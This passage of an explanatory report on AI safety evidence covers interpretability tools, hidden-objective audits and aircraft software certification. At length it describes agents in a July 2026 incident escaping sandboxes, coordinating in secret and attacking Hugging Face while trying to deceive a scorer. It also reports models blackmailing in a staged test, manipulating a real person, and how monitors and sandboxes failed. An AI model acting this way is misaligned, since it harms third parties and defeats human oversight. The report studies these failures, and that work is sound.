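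Wang and colleagues infer that a model learns many characters in pretraining, including nasty ones, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the characters that would give it, along with the rest of their behaviour. Nadaf's work on a single open model supports this. He extracted a small set of persona directions before any fine-tuning and removed them from the activations throughout training, and the share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Removing random directions had no effect. But removing the persona directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow task, so a company could not use this method to teach the task without the misalignment.

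Steering any model hard enough will make it behave oddly, so Vetter and colleagues also steered with random units for comparison. These almost never caused coherent misalignment, while one hand-picked unit in Google's Gemma 3 produced it in 62% of answers, more than fine-tuning had. Only a fifth of the hand-picked units caused it, though, and those whose activity had risen most were no more likely to do so than the others. A unit's label is therefore a useful hint about what the unit does, but researchers still have to test it.

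The misalignment was easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues trained the insecure-code model on secure code for 35 steps, about 120 examples by their count, and its misalignment score fell to 0.1%, which came from one ambiguous answer. Training on the same amount of correct health advice instead lowered the score to 0.5%, but that model still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code. In a wider set of tests, some misbehaviour had not returned to its original level after 180 steps. Anthropic's reward-hacking model is a reason for caution, since its safety training also looked successful until researchers tested the model as a coding agent.

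The persona unit's activity also rose early, when only 5% of the training data was bad and the model still scored 0% for misalignment. It rose too in the version of GPT-4o that had learned to cheat on tests. If this holds in other models, a developer could stop a training run before any behavioural test showed a problem.

### Searching a model for a hidden objective

OpenAI's researchers knew what they were looking for and could compare the model with the version from before the change, but an auditor may have neither advantage. In March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic created a harder test in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They taught a model that the software scoring answers during training has certain biases, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate, and trained it to seek high scores while hiding that aim from users. Then they asked four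 teams, who knew none of this, to find out what was wrong with the model.

The three teams that succeeded had the model's weights and training data, and between them they used sparse autoencoders, probing questions and searches of the data. The fourth team could only chat with the model, as a customer would, and it failed. The result suggests that outside auditors need more access than customers have. But there were only four teams, and the weights and data were provided together, so the result doesn't show how much the autoencoders contributed, and searching the training data could have been enough.

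In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a larger test that could show which tools worked better. They made 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country, and trained out most of their tendency to confess. An automated investigator built on a small Claude model questioned each one and then made ten guesses about what it was hiding. Every version of the investigator could chat with the model it was testing, and most also had one extra tool.

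| Extra tool | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A helper model that writes varied passages for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| A helper model that gets the model to write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| A helper model that supplies the opening words of the model's reply | 51.6% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools work without access to the model's internals. Some tools that use the internals helped with the easier models, but sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any kind of model. Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could produce good evidence without helping, because the investigator ignored the evidence or could not tell it from noise. A more capable investigator might do better, but the best result was 58% with ten guesses allowed, and the failures would matter a great deal if the hidden behaviour were dangerous.

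### Where sparse autoencoders fall short

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, which had invested heavily in sparse autoencoders, tried using them for the practical task of detecting whether a user's prompt has a harmful purpose. They compared them with a linear probe, a much simpler method that learns a weight for each activation from labelled examples and adds up the weighted activations. They trained both on some jailbreaks and tested them on others.

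The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. A single autoencoder unit could not fit the training examples. About 20 units could, but they did clearly worse than the probe on the new jailbreaks. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap. A probe trained on the activations the autoencoder reconstructed was also worse than one trained on the originals, so the autoencoder seems to have lost information that the task needed. The team scaled back its basic research on autoencoders.

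Others reached similar conclusions. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues matched the results of sparse autoencoders with simple alternatives, even on tasks where autoencoders had looked promising, such as spotting poor data. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues tested autoencoders on artificial data with known components, and the autoencoders recovered 9% of them.

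These failures are compatible with OpenAI's success. A probe needs labelled examples of what it should detect, and nobody had examples of a "toxic persona" until the autoencoder's results led researchers to look for one. The autoencoder could reveal that concept without finding every other concept in GPT-4o. Smith and colleagues likewise expect autoencoders to remain useful for investigating puzzling failures, and used theirs to discover that the harmful and harmless prompts in their data differed in formatting. For known dangers, though, linear probes appear to be better detectors, and they need less compute.

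### Reading words that a model does not write

The newest method is the Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published in July 2026. It estimates how, on average over a thousand prompts, a small change in the activations at one layer would alter the words the model produces later. Applied to the activations at a given moment, it produces a ranked list of words the model is disposed to use, whether or not it ever writes them.

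Gurnee and colleagues tried the lens on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a staged test, in which the model works as an email assistant and learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. As the model read about the affair, the lens showed "leverage" and "blackmail", but also "fake" and "fictional". The model did not attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs. After the researchers suppressed the directions linked to words such as "fake" and "test scenario", it attempted blackmail in 13 runs, or 7%.

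The model made no blackmail attempts in the original 180 runs. That would have looked like good evidence of safety, since the 3/*n* rule suggests a true rate below about 1.7%. But this reasoning assumes the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. Suppressing parts of a model may also disturb it in other ways, so the 7% rate cannot be used to predict how often it would blackmail a real executive. It does show that some of the good behaviour depended on the model treating the scenario as staged.

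The lens also worked on the two deliberately misaligned models. On ordinary coding requests, the reward-hacking model's lists contained "fake", "secretly" and "fraud", which were almost absent from a normal model's. In the model with the hidden objective, "reward" and "bias" appeared even when the user asked for a simple sum. But the researchers knew each model's secret and counted words that fitted it. An auditor who didn't know the secret would have to notice "bias" in a list made up mostly of words like "chat" and "assistant", and guess what it meant.

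The lens also finds only concepts that match a single word or word fragment, and its readings from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) estimates that the patterns the lens reads make up less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. When researchers deleted those patterns, the model could still write fluently but lost nearly all its ability to reason in several steps, which suggests that a complicated scheme would have to use patterns the lens can read. Gurnee and colleagues caution that a well-practised bad habit might not need them.

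### Whether people need to understand a system they rely on

If methods for looking inside models remain this patchy, one response is to avoid opaque models wherever mistakes are serious. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued for this in a 2019 article, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*. She reasons that an explanation added to an opaque model must sometimes be wrong, because one that always matched the model could replace it. She also disputes the common view that readable models are less accurate. With structured data such as medical or criminal records, she finds that the gap usually disappears once researchers have processed the data. One of her examples is a model that uses three short rules to predict whether a person will be arrested again, based on age, sex and number of previous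 offences. It is about as accurate as a commercial product that may use more than 130 factors.

A readable model lets people catch mistakes that testing can miss. In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues described a rule-based model, built to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, that had learned that asthma lowers the risk. Pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often in the records, because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. A system that sent them home as low-risk would have scored well on past records and killed people. The researchers found the fault because they could read the rule, and they decided against using a more accurate neural network that had probably learned the same pattern.

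Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, took the other side the same year in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they still do not fully know why lithium steadies mood. They accept such treatments because trials show that they help, and they have abandoned others that had a convincing theory but failed in trials. London concludes that regulators should require proof that a system is accurate for a specific use and forbid other uses, and that insisting on explanations could lead to deaths if the opaque system is more accurate.

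Rudin and London disagree less than their titles suggest, since neither would have much reason to reject an opaque system that was clearly better than any readable one, or to prefer one that was not. Much of their dispute is about how often opaque systems are clearly better. The sepsis alarm supports Rudin to some extent. Its first version was a logistic regression, simple enough to read, and a doctor shown its inputs might have objected that antibiotics were among them. But Epic kept the model proprietary, and most of its faults came to light through the kind of testing that London wants. Nobody has a readable model that can do the work of a chatbot or coding agent, so Rudin's advice amounts to keeping such systems away from high-stakes decisions.

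London's comparison with drugs depends on features of a drug that a language model may lack. Every aspirin tablet contains the same substance, but training GPT-4o on a few thousand new examples can change its behaviour so much that earlier tests no longer describe it. Aspirin also acts the same way in a trial as at home, whereas Sonnet 4.5 behaved better when its activations represented the situation as staged. AI assistants also receive text that attackers design to make them fail, a problem aspirin does not have.

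Testing can substitute for understanding when a system shares those features of a drug. An X-ray classifier is a good candidate if it stays fixed, sees the same kinds of patients as in its trial and faces no attackers, provided that its mistakes come to light and are common enough for a trial to count. A general-purpose agent that its developer keeps retraining is a poor candidate. Interpretability cannot yet make up for the limits of testing, because the best tools still miss many planted behaviours. It is most useful when a developer has both the old and new versions of a model, as OpenAI did, because comparing them can show that something has changed in areas nobody thought to test.

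## The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by AI agents under test

Developers who cannot work out a model's aims by examining its internals have to let it act and watch what it does. They do this in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer meant to keep the model from affecting anything outside it. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for AI developers. Nobody had told them to do this, and OpenAI took nine days to find out.

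Two detailed accounts appeared on 26 August. OpenAI gave its own in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer technical report. For the other, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), two of them from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, spent six days at OpenAI reading the agents' messages and transcripts. Their *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* reconstructs what the agents did and why. OpenAI asked them to look only at the days around the attack, as Fortune (2026) pointed out, so they did not study how the behaviour arose in training or whether OpenAI's remedies would work.

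### From a practice test to a real company

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which has 898 tasks. In each one, the agent must use a known weakness in a piece of software to retrieve a hidden string of characters, called a flag. To find out the most a model can do, OpenAI runs the test without the safeguards in its products.

From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone and without internet access. About 95% of the agents that later joined the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release and had trained to be highly persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

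Some agents found they could leave messages for one another on a service that OpenAI provided for installing software. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files this way, and about 700 of them had taken part in the attack. Agents had done something similar for two months.

| Date | What agents did | What people knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training left a note asking others for a missing file | |
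| Late May | Agents reached the internet without permission | An internal OpenAI team noticed this and the messages |
| 26–27 June | Agents took administrator control of the shared service | A security tool raised an alert; staff traced it to ExploitGym and let the run continue |
| 4–7 July | Their traffic crashed the service | Staff rebuilt it, which wiped the messages, and resumed testing |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board | |
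| 10 July | An agent found 14 Hugging Face login credentials that users had exposed online | |
| 11–13 July | Hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face | Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July |
| 16–17 July | | Hugging Face announced a break-in; OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether its own data was safe |
| 19 July | Agents gained administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster | A security tool raised an alert |
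| 20–21 July | | OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in, then said so publicly |

The agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers. In under 13 hours they went from controlling one server process to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines. They took credentials, some private data and four private code repositories. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or its products.

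Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises the chances OpenAI missed. One team had noticed the messages in May, but the managers who handled the July outage did not know that a message board existed or why it mattered, so when staff rebuilt the service, they closed one way in and restarted the same test with the same model.

### What the agents seemed to want

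The agents were trying to pass the test. Within hours of setting up the message board, they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without doing it. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and concluded that the scoring software would also check how they had obtained the flag. They spent the next days looking for a way to deceive this check, and most of those that attacked Hugging Face were trying to find out how the check worked. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so they could have submitted their flags on the first night and received full marks.

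Wijk and colleagues had an AI model sort the reasons that 100 agents gave as they joined the attack. An agent could have several.

| Reason for joining | Agents, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Access and credentials that might be useful to all | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

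The reasons come from each agent's chain of thought, the reasoning text that a language model writes before it answers or acts. The investigators had no time to check the sorting in detail. They had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the transcripts, although agents running on that model had joined the attack. They found that the model made errors and tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

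The agents' reasoning text contains little sign of hostility. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own account, concluded that the agent he studied "wasn't trying to break things", Fortune reported. But the agents knew they were exceeding their task. One noted that its user had authorised an attack only on the test target, not on Hugging Face. Another reasoned that the attack was out of scope but that it should continue because its task was impossible and its peers were taking part. A few refused to join. The board also vetoed a proposal to email a real researcher to get access to a dataset, because this would be social engineering, meaning an attempt to trick a person. Among roughly 1,300 transcripts, between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none did.

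Many agents also put the group's work ahead of their own tasks. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own task so that others could learn from the result. In a case OpenAI describes, an agent stopped because it had no permission to run code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation. Email assistants that obey a stranger's hidden instructions have the same weakness, but here the agents misdirected one another without an attacker planting anything.

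### Goals learned in training

OpenAI traced much of this behaviour to training. Reinforcement learning makes rewarded behaviour more likely. One agent had to recreate a software library that it was not allowed to see. It found a way into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a high reward. OpenAI later searched the reasoning text from a training run that had contributed to the research model. It found that this kind of probing had become more common as the run went on, as had serious forms of unauthorised communication, such as passing data to other agents.

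Anthropic's reward-hacking model had learned how to cheat from invented documents, but OpenAI did not deliberately teach its agents to cheat. The company had trained its models to work together through an approved tool, and believes they generalised from this to working together without one.

The agents' persistence made matters worse. Before the incident, no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks in any of OpenAI's attempts. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that a model had solved before. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to find and use the board.

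Developers want persistent agents, since one that gives up at the first obstacle is of little use. But the training rewarded success and seldom rewarded an agent for recognising that a task was broken. OpenAI says it is now expanding the graders that reward this recognition. It calls the incident an "outlier scenario", a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from peers. Impossible tasks are not rare in its training, however. OpenAI explains in the same report that, at the scale of its training runs, infrastructure faults make it difficult to ensure that every task can be solved as intended.

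### Isolation and monitoring

OpenAI had tested its sandbox before the incident, but the agents got past it by finding flaws in supporting software that neither OpenAI nor the software's maker knew about. This is a form of distribution shift, because the engineers had checked the sandbox against the attacks they expected, and the research model was better at finding flaws than the models they had in mind. Containing an older model is therefore weak evidence that a sandbox will contain a newer one.

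Monitoring failed because OpenAI did not run its automated monitors, which read chains of thought for signs of misbehaviour, on these evaluations, the work most likely to involve hacking. It already ran them on many training runs and on most of its employees' use of coding agents. The evaluations also lacked the other protections that OpenAI's customers get. In experiments after the incident, the ordinary instructions and software that surround its products cut the model's tendency to attack outside systems more than a hundredfold.

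This is good news for customers but reflects less well on the model. If a change in its surroundings can alter its behaviour by a factor of a hundred, training has not made it reliably reluctant to break into other people's computers.

OpenAI also says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI had improved those monitors with hindsight, much as Uber tested its repaired software on the Tempe crash. An alert also helps only if staff act on it, and in June they received one and let the test continue. Under OpenAI's new rule, staff who receive a severe alert should pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

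### Tests that a model can game

ExploitGym was meant to measure how well a model can exploit one known weakness in one program. An agent that submitted a flag obtained by other means would have scored a success without showing that skill, so a high score would have overstated the model's ability at the task. The benchmark also did not measure the model's ability to break into a real company, which OpenAI learned about from the incident.

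Cheating also distorts estimates of models' general abilities. METR's estimate of the length of task that GPT-5.6 Sol can complete half the time ranges from 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR scores the attempts in which the model cheated. A developer that required extra precautions for models able to do a week's work, or about 40 hours, could not tell from this estimate whether the rule applied.

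Neither end of the range is obviously right. Scoring every cheat as a failure may understate the model's ability, because it might have succeeded without cheating. Scoring cheats as successes gives it credit for work it did not do. Better-designed tasks would narrow the range, but designing them requires finding loopholes before the models do.

### Breaches during other tests

At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed similar incidents that it had found by searching its own records. They dated back to April and involved three Claude models, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Anthropic attributed them to faults in how the test environments had been set up. Simmons's *Anthropic AI Testing Mishap Underscores Need for Stronger Operational Controls, Experts Say* (2026) reports that security experts accepted this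 explanation but drew a wider lesson about how companies control what automated systems can reach.

These cases show a less serious failure than OpenAI's. A misconfigured test leaves real systems within reach, and a model told to hack whatever it finds may not realise that the target is real. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, got through a boundary and wrote that they should not be there.

Neither company disclosures nor the incident collections can be used to calculate a failure rate. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, has supplied one of the few rates available. *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026* (Cross, 2026) reports that agents took unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of the institute's 122 test runs, or 8%. With so few runs, the true rate in that test could plausibly be from about 5% to 14%. The rate comes from cyber tests, which push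 a model towards hacking, so it is weak evidence about agents doing office work.

One of the institute's tests that summer led to a longer attack. Anthropic's Mythos 5 had to retrieve data from a simulated network. When its first attempts failed, it created fake identities to press a real person outside the test to approve malicious code. Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed the episode and found it very hard to turn the model away from the attack, even after telling it that it was on the wrong path and dealing with real people. Anthropic says its newer models are less likely to do this.

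Smaller models also overstep, even outside hacking tests. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5, assigned to invent and carry out sample tasks on random webpages, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The police system marked the tip as spam and nobody followed it up.

### Judging a model that nobody can fully inspect

Tools for inspecting a model's internals, such as sparse autoencoders, still miss many planted behaviours, so developers rely mainly on behavioural tests, in which they put a model in a situation and record what it does. These tests are easy to repeat and understand, but they cover only the situations that someone thought to set up. OpenAI had apparently not thought to test what a thousand agents would do once they found one another. A model may also behave better when it recognises a test, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did in the staged blackmail experiment.

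In chain-of-thought monitoring, the monitor reads whatever the model writes while it works, so nobody has to guess the situation in advance. But the method depends on the model writing down what matters. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) defines monitorability as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that writes that it intends to cheat is more monitorable than one that cheats without mentioning it.

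Developers can accidentally destroy this property. If they penalise a model whenever its reasoning mentions cheating, they may teach it to keep cheating without mentioning it. OpenAI tries not to train on chains of thought, and Wijk and colleagues suspect this is partly why the agents in July wrote so freely while trying to deceive the scorer.

OpenAI has since found that monitorability fell with GPT-6 Astra, the more capable model it released in September. The model may not be hiding anything, since a more capable model may simply need to write less down, but the effect on safety is the same. Suppose, with invented figures, that a monitor misses 2% of an older model's dangerous actions and 6% of a newer model's. The newer model would have to misbehave a third as often to do the same harm, and even less often per task because developers are giving it more work.

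A safety case is a structured argument, backed by such evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Regulators of nuclear plants and other dangerous industries have long asked for them. A safety case for the July evaluation might have rested on four claims.

| Claim | Evidence in early July | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Agents cannot reach outside systems | OpenAI had tested the sandbox | Agents found unknown flaws |
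| Agents cannot work together | Each had its own sandbox | They shared a service, and some staff had seen messages there in May |
| Monitors will catch misbehaviour | Monitors worked on other kinds of work | They were not running |
| Staff will stop a dangerous run | Staff were on call | They had let a run continue in June |

Writing this down would have helped with the last three claims. Anyone asked to show that monitors covered the evaluation would have found that they did not. But a written argument addresses only the failures its authors think of, so the claim about the sandbox would probably have survived review, because the evidence for it was real and its weakness was unknown.

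On 28 September OpenAI proposed that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, meaning one that trains the most advanced models. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" but says they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings new and complicated behaviour. The proposal's coverage of training matters because the July agents ran on a model that would never have reached a pre-release review.

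The same day, OpenAI announced it was delaying its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised safety concerns. OpenAI said that the model was much better at completing tasks but that the company had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour.

### New weaknesses since the repairs

Despite strengthened controls, another escape occurred in September, when a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. It then had teams of its own agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October without internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). One of the flaws was in Brotli, a widely used data-compression tool, and would have let attackers run their own code on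 other companies' systems.

This is better evidence than there was for the July sandbox, because the testers were as capable as the models to be contained. But any search can miss flaws. The next model may find one that this model missed, just as new attackers found weaknesses in the Go program KataGo after each round of defence.

On 22 October METR and Redwood reported that a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems had found several new vulnerabilities, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched those that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this. By then OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. The figure counts notifications, not successful break-ins, but it makes the July incident look less like an isolated event.

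By 18 November OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before public release. It still held GPT-6.1 Astra back. It monitors frontier models in most settings, including all internal use with tools, and says it cannot yet fully rely on a model's alignment to prevent harm during research. For now it depends on sandboxes and monitors, both of which had failed that summer.

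### From a break-in to a catastrophe

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by a large international group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, lists loss of control among the risks of advanced AI. This means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. The report, published months before the break-in, acknowledges that experts disagree widely about how likely this is. It also warns that models have become better at telling tests from real use and at finding loopholes in tests.

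The argument that today's weaknesses could lead to a catastrophe goes roughly as follows. Training gives models habits that nobody chose, such as cheating, and developers can't reliably detect them. Models are getting better at hacking and at working for long periods without help, so the same habits can do more damage. Companies are giving them more access and running more of them. Isolation and monitoring will sometimes fail, and more capable models can exploit a failure further. Every factor in the harm formula could therefore rise at once. Most failures would still be reversible, as the Hugging Face break-in was, but a single irreversible one would be enough to cause a catastrophe.

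According to Associated Press, critics in the industry have argued that many of these incidents were security lapses, which companies know how to fix. That explanation fits Anthropic's misconfigured tests and the September escape well, but the July incident only in part. Better isolation would have prevented the July break-in, but so would a model that stopped when it noticed it had left its task, and OpenAI itself lists the models' misalignment among the causes. Even where the explanation fits, configuration errors are common in every large computer system, so a plan that depends on avoiding them will not stay safe for long.

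The harm in July was also small. Hugging Face lost some private data and had to rebuild trust in its systems, but no one was hurt. The agents never achieved their aim, got in one another's way and mostly stopped when their runs ended on 12 July. Nothing suggests that they tried to keep running or to copy themselves. A catastrophe would need systems that can survive attempts to shut them down and can either act in the physical world or persuade people to act for them. The incident provides little evidence of these abilities.

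The strength of this reply depends on why the harm was small. If the agents held back because of limits they had learned, that is reassuring, and the refusals and the veto are some evidence that they did. If they did little damage because it would not have helped them pass a test, a different task might have led to more. The investigators could not settle this because their remit did not cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigations to cover that question and to check whether a developer's remedies address the root causes.

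Another reply is that developers did stop. OpenAI paused the training of models it meant to release, kept its largest planned run on hold, paused again in September and held back a finished model, all to its own disadvantage. A company that does this is not ignoring the risks, and the outside investigation was more open than most industries allow after an accident.

However, the pauses all came after something had gone wrong. In June, when OpenAI would have lost little by stopping one test, staff decided that it was unnecessary. The pauses were also voluntary, and a competitor could decide differently. OpenAI expects other companies' models to have comparable abilities soon, including some that anyone can download, and no one can recall a model once the public has downloaded it.

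The hardest thing to judge is whether developers will get warnings in time. One of the July investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident a major warning shot that might be the last. So far it has not been, as the October disclosures revealed several more. But most of what people know about the July agents comes from reasoning text that the agents did little to tailor to human readers. If agents' reasoning keeps getting harder to monitor, investigators of a later incident could have the same record of actions but far less idea of what the agents were trying to do.

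## Aircraft certification: neural networks held to a mature standard

A manufacturer has to convince a regulator that an aircraft design is safe before it can carry passengers, and a component whose safety is in doubt cannot fly. Engineers would like to use neural networks, the layered learned models behind most current AI, in aircraft, but regulators have so far found it hard to say what evidence would be enough.

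### One failure in a billion hours

The best-known target for civil airliners is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculate that if 1,000 aircraft fly for 30 years at this rate, the chance that at least one of them has such a failure is about 10%. They consider the target reasonable because an aircraft has many critical systems, each of which adds its own chance of failure.

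Nobody can show by testing alone that a system fails no more than once per billion flight hours. Under the 3/*p* rule, which gave the number of crash-free miles for driverless cars, 95% confidence requires 3 billion hours without a failure. One aircraft flying day and night would need about 340,000 years.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, starts from a stricter requirement, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets it fails on average once in 10 billion hours. The first failure would take an average of 1.14 million years to appear in tests of one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

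The first of two shortcuts they examined is to fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate from the improvement. They fitted such a model to records from six experimental programs and calculated how long it would take to find the last bug that needed fixing. The estimates ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years, because the remaining bugs rarely cause failures. Littlewood and Strigini add that any repair may introduce a new fault, which only another long test could rule out.

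The other shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority result. Suppose each version fails once in a million runs and the program runs once a second. If the versions fail independently, the chance that two fail together within an hour is about one in 100 million. If they don't, it could be as high as one in 100. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of a program processed a million inputs and failed together far more often than independence would predict. AI agents that run on the same model have the same problem when one checks another.

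Littlewood and Strigini give a simple formula for what a clean test is worth. If an observer with no earlier knowledge of a system watches it run for *t* hours without a failure, the chance that it will run for another *s* hours is

*t* / (*t* + *s*)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, a system has an even chance of running another 1,000 hours without one, but only a 0.1% chance of running another million. An observer needs some other reason to trust the system to claim higher reliability.

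### How flight software gets approved

Regulators therefore approve software based on how engineers built it and do not ask for a measured failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini note that the billion-hour requirement excludes software faults. The standard for approval is known as DO-178C in the United States and ED-12C in Europe.

Engineers first decide how bad a failure would be, since more dangerous software needs stricter checks. They write requirements for what the software must do, break these into detailed ones and write code to meet them. They record which requirement each piece of code serves, test every requirement and measure which code the tests run. For example, if an alarm must sound when the landing gear is up below 500 feet, a reviewer can find the lines that compare the altitude with 500. The engineers must justify or remove any code that serves no requirement.

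This method finds many mistakes, but it doesn't prove that none are left. *Design for validation* quotes the head of avionics at Britain's Civil Aviation Authority, which had approved the Airbus A320, as conceding that the authority could not fully verify the aircraft's software. The method's good record is only modest evidence that it will work for the next product. By another of Littlewood and Strigini's formulas, if a method has succeeded in all of *n* projects, its expected chance of succeeding on the next one is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After 20 successes that is about 95%, which leaves a chance of failure of about 5%, far higher than one in a billion.

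*Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a paper with contributions from engineers at Airbus, Thales and other companies, explains that the method fails for a trained network because data, rather than instructions, determines the network's behaviour. The program that runs a network is short and easy to trace, since it mostly multiplies and adds. But the network's behaviour depends on its weights, and no single weight can be traced to a requirement. Measuring which code the tests have run doesn't help either, because one input runs nearly all of it.

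*Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae, 2019) suggests that engineers instead treat a description of the test data as the requirement and a description of the training data as the design. In its example for a self-driving car, 40% of the test data comes from fine days, 30% from fine nights, 20% from rainy days and 10% from rainy nights, and each condition has its own required accuracy. This gives reviewers a requirement and a design to trace, but the accuracies in the example are 80% to 90%, and no test set of practical size could show that a network fails no more than once in a billion hours.

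### A collision-avoidance table that was too big

ACAS Xu is a system that warns drones about nearby aircraft. It takes seven inputs, including the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the speeds of both aircraft and its own previous advice. It then advises a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or reports that the drone is "clear of conflict".

The collision avoidance system's designers calculated the best advice in advance and stored it in a table. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) explain in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* that the full table took up hundreds of gigabytes. After the designers thinned it out, it still held five scores for each of 120 million situations, which took more than 2 gigabytes. Any modern phone could hold that, but approved aircraft computers are old, and getting new ones approved is slow and expensive.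 The researchers estimated that a version under 120 megabytes would fit on the approved computers.

They trained a neural network to reproduce the scores, which cut the storage needed about a thousandfold. Ordinary training kept the scores close to the table's but often changed the advice, because the best two options can have almost the same score. When the table recommended a turn, the network recommended the same turn only 72% to 74% of the time. They then put a heavier penalty on errors that would change the advice, and agreement rose to between 90% and 94%.

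In millions of simulated encounters, the network did better than the table on most measures of safety and efficiency and slightly worse on one. Julian and colleagues attribute this to the network's smooth output, whereas the table's output jumps between stored situations. To make the system faster, they later split the network into 45 small ones, which together need less than 3 megabytes.

These networks were a prototype. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) still describes ACAS Xu as running on lookup tables, and proposes shrinking them with chains of yes-or-no decisions instead of neural networks.

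### How to prove something about a network

The evidence for earlier versions of the system included simulations of 1.5 million encounters. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) argued in *Reluplex* that such simulations were not enough for a neural network, which could behave badly between any two tested points. Their program, also called Reluplex, can check all the points in a range at once.

To check a property, the researchers give the program the range of inputs, the network's arithmetic and the opposite of what they want to be true. The program searches for numbers that fit all three. If it finds some, they give a counterexample, an input for which the network violates the property. If it proves that there are none, the property holds for every input in the range.

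The networks are hard to search because of their units, each of which adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. A toy network with two units shows the difficulty:

*y* = max(0, *x*) + max(0, −*x*)

Suppose the rule is that *y* never exceeds 1 when *x* is between −1 and 1. Each unit can reach 1, so adding their maximums gives a crude upper bound of 2 for *y*. But if *x* is zero or positive, the second unit outputs zero and *y* equals *x*, which is at most 1. If *x* is negative, the first unit outputs zero and *y* equals −*x*, which is also at most 1. These two short calculations prove the rule for all of the infinitely many values of *x* in the range.

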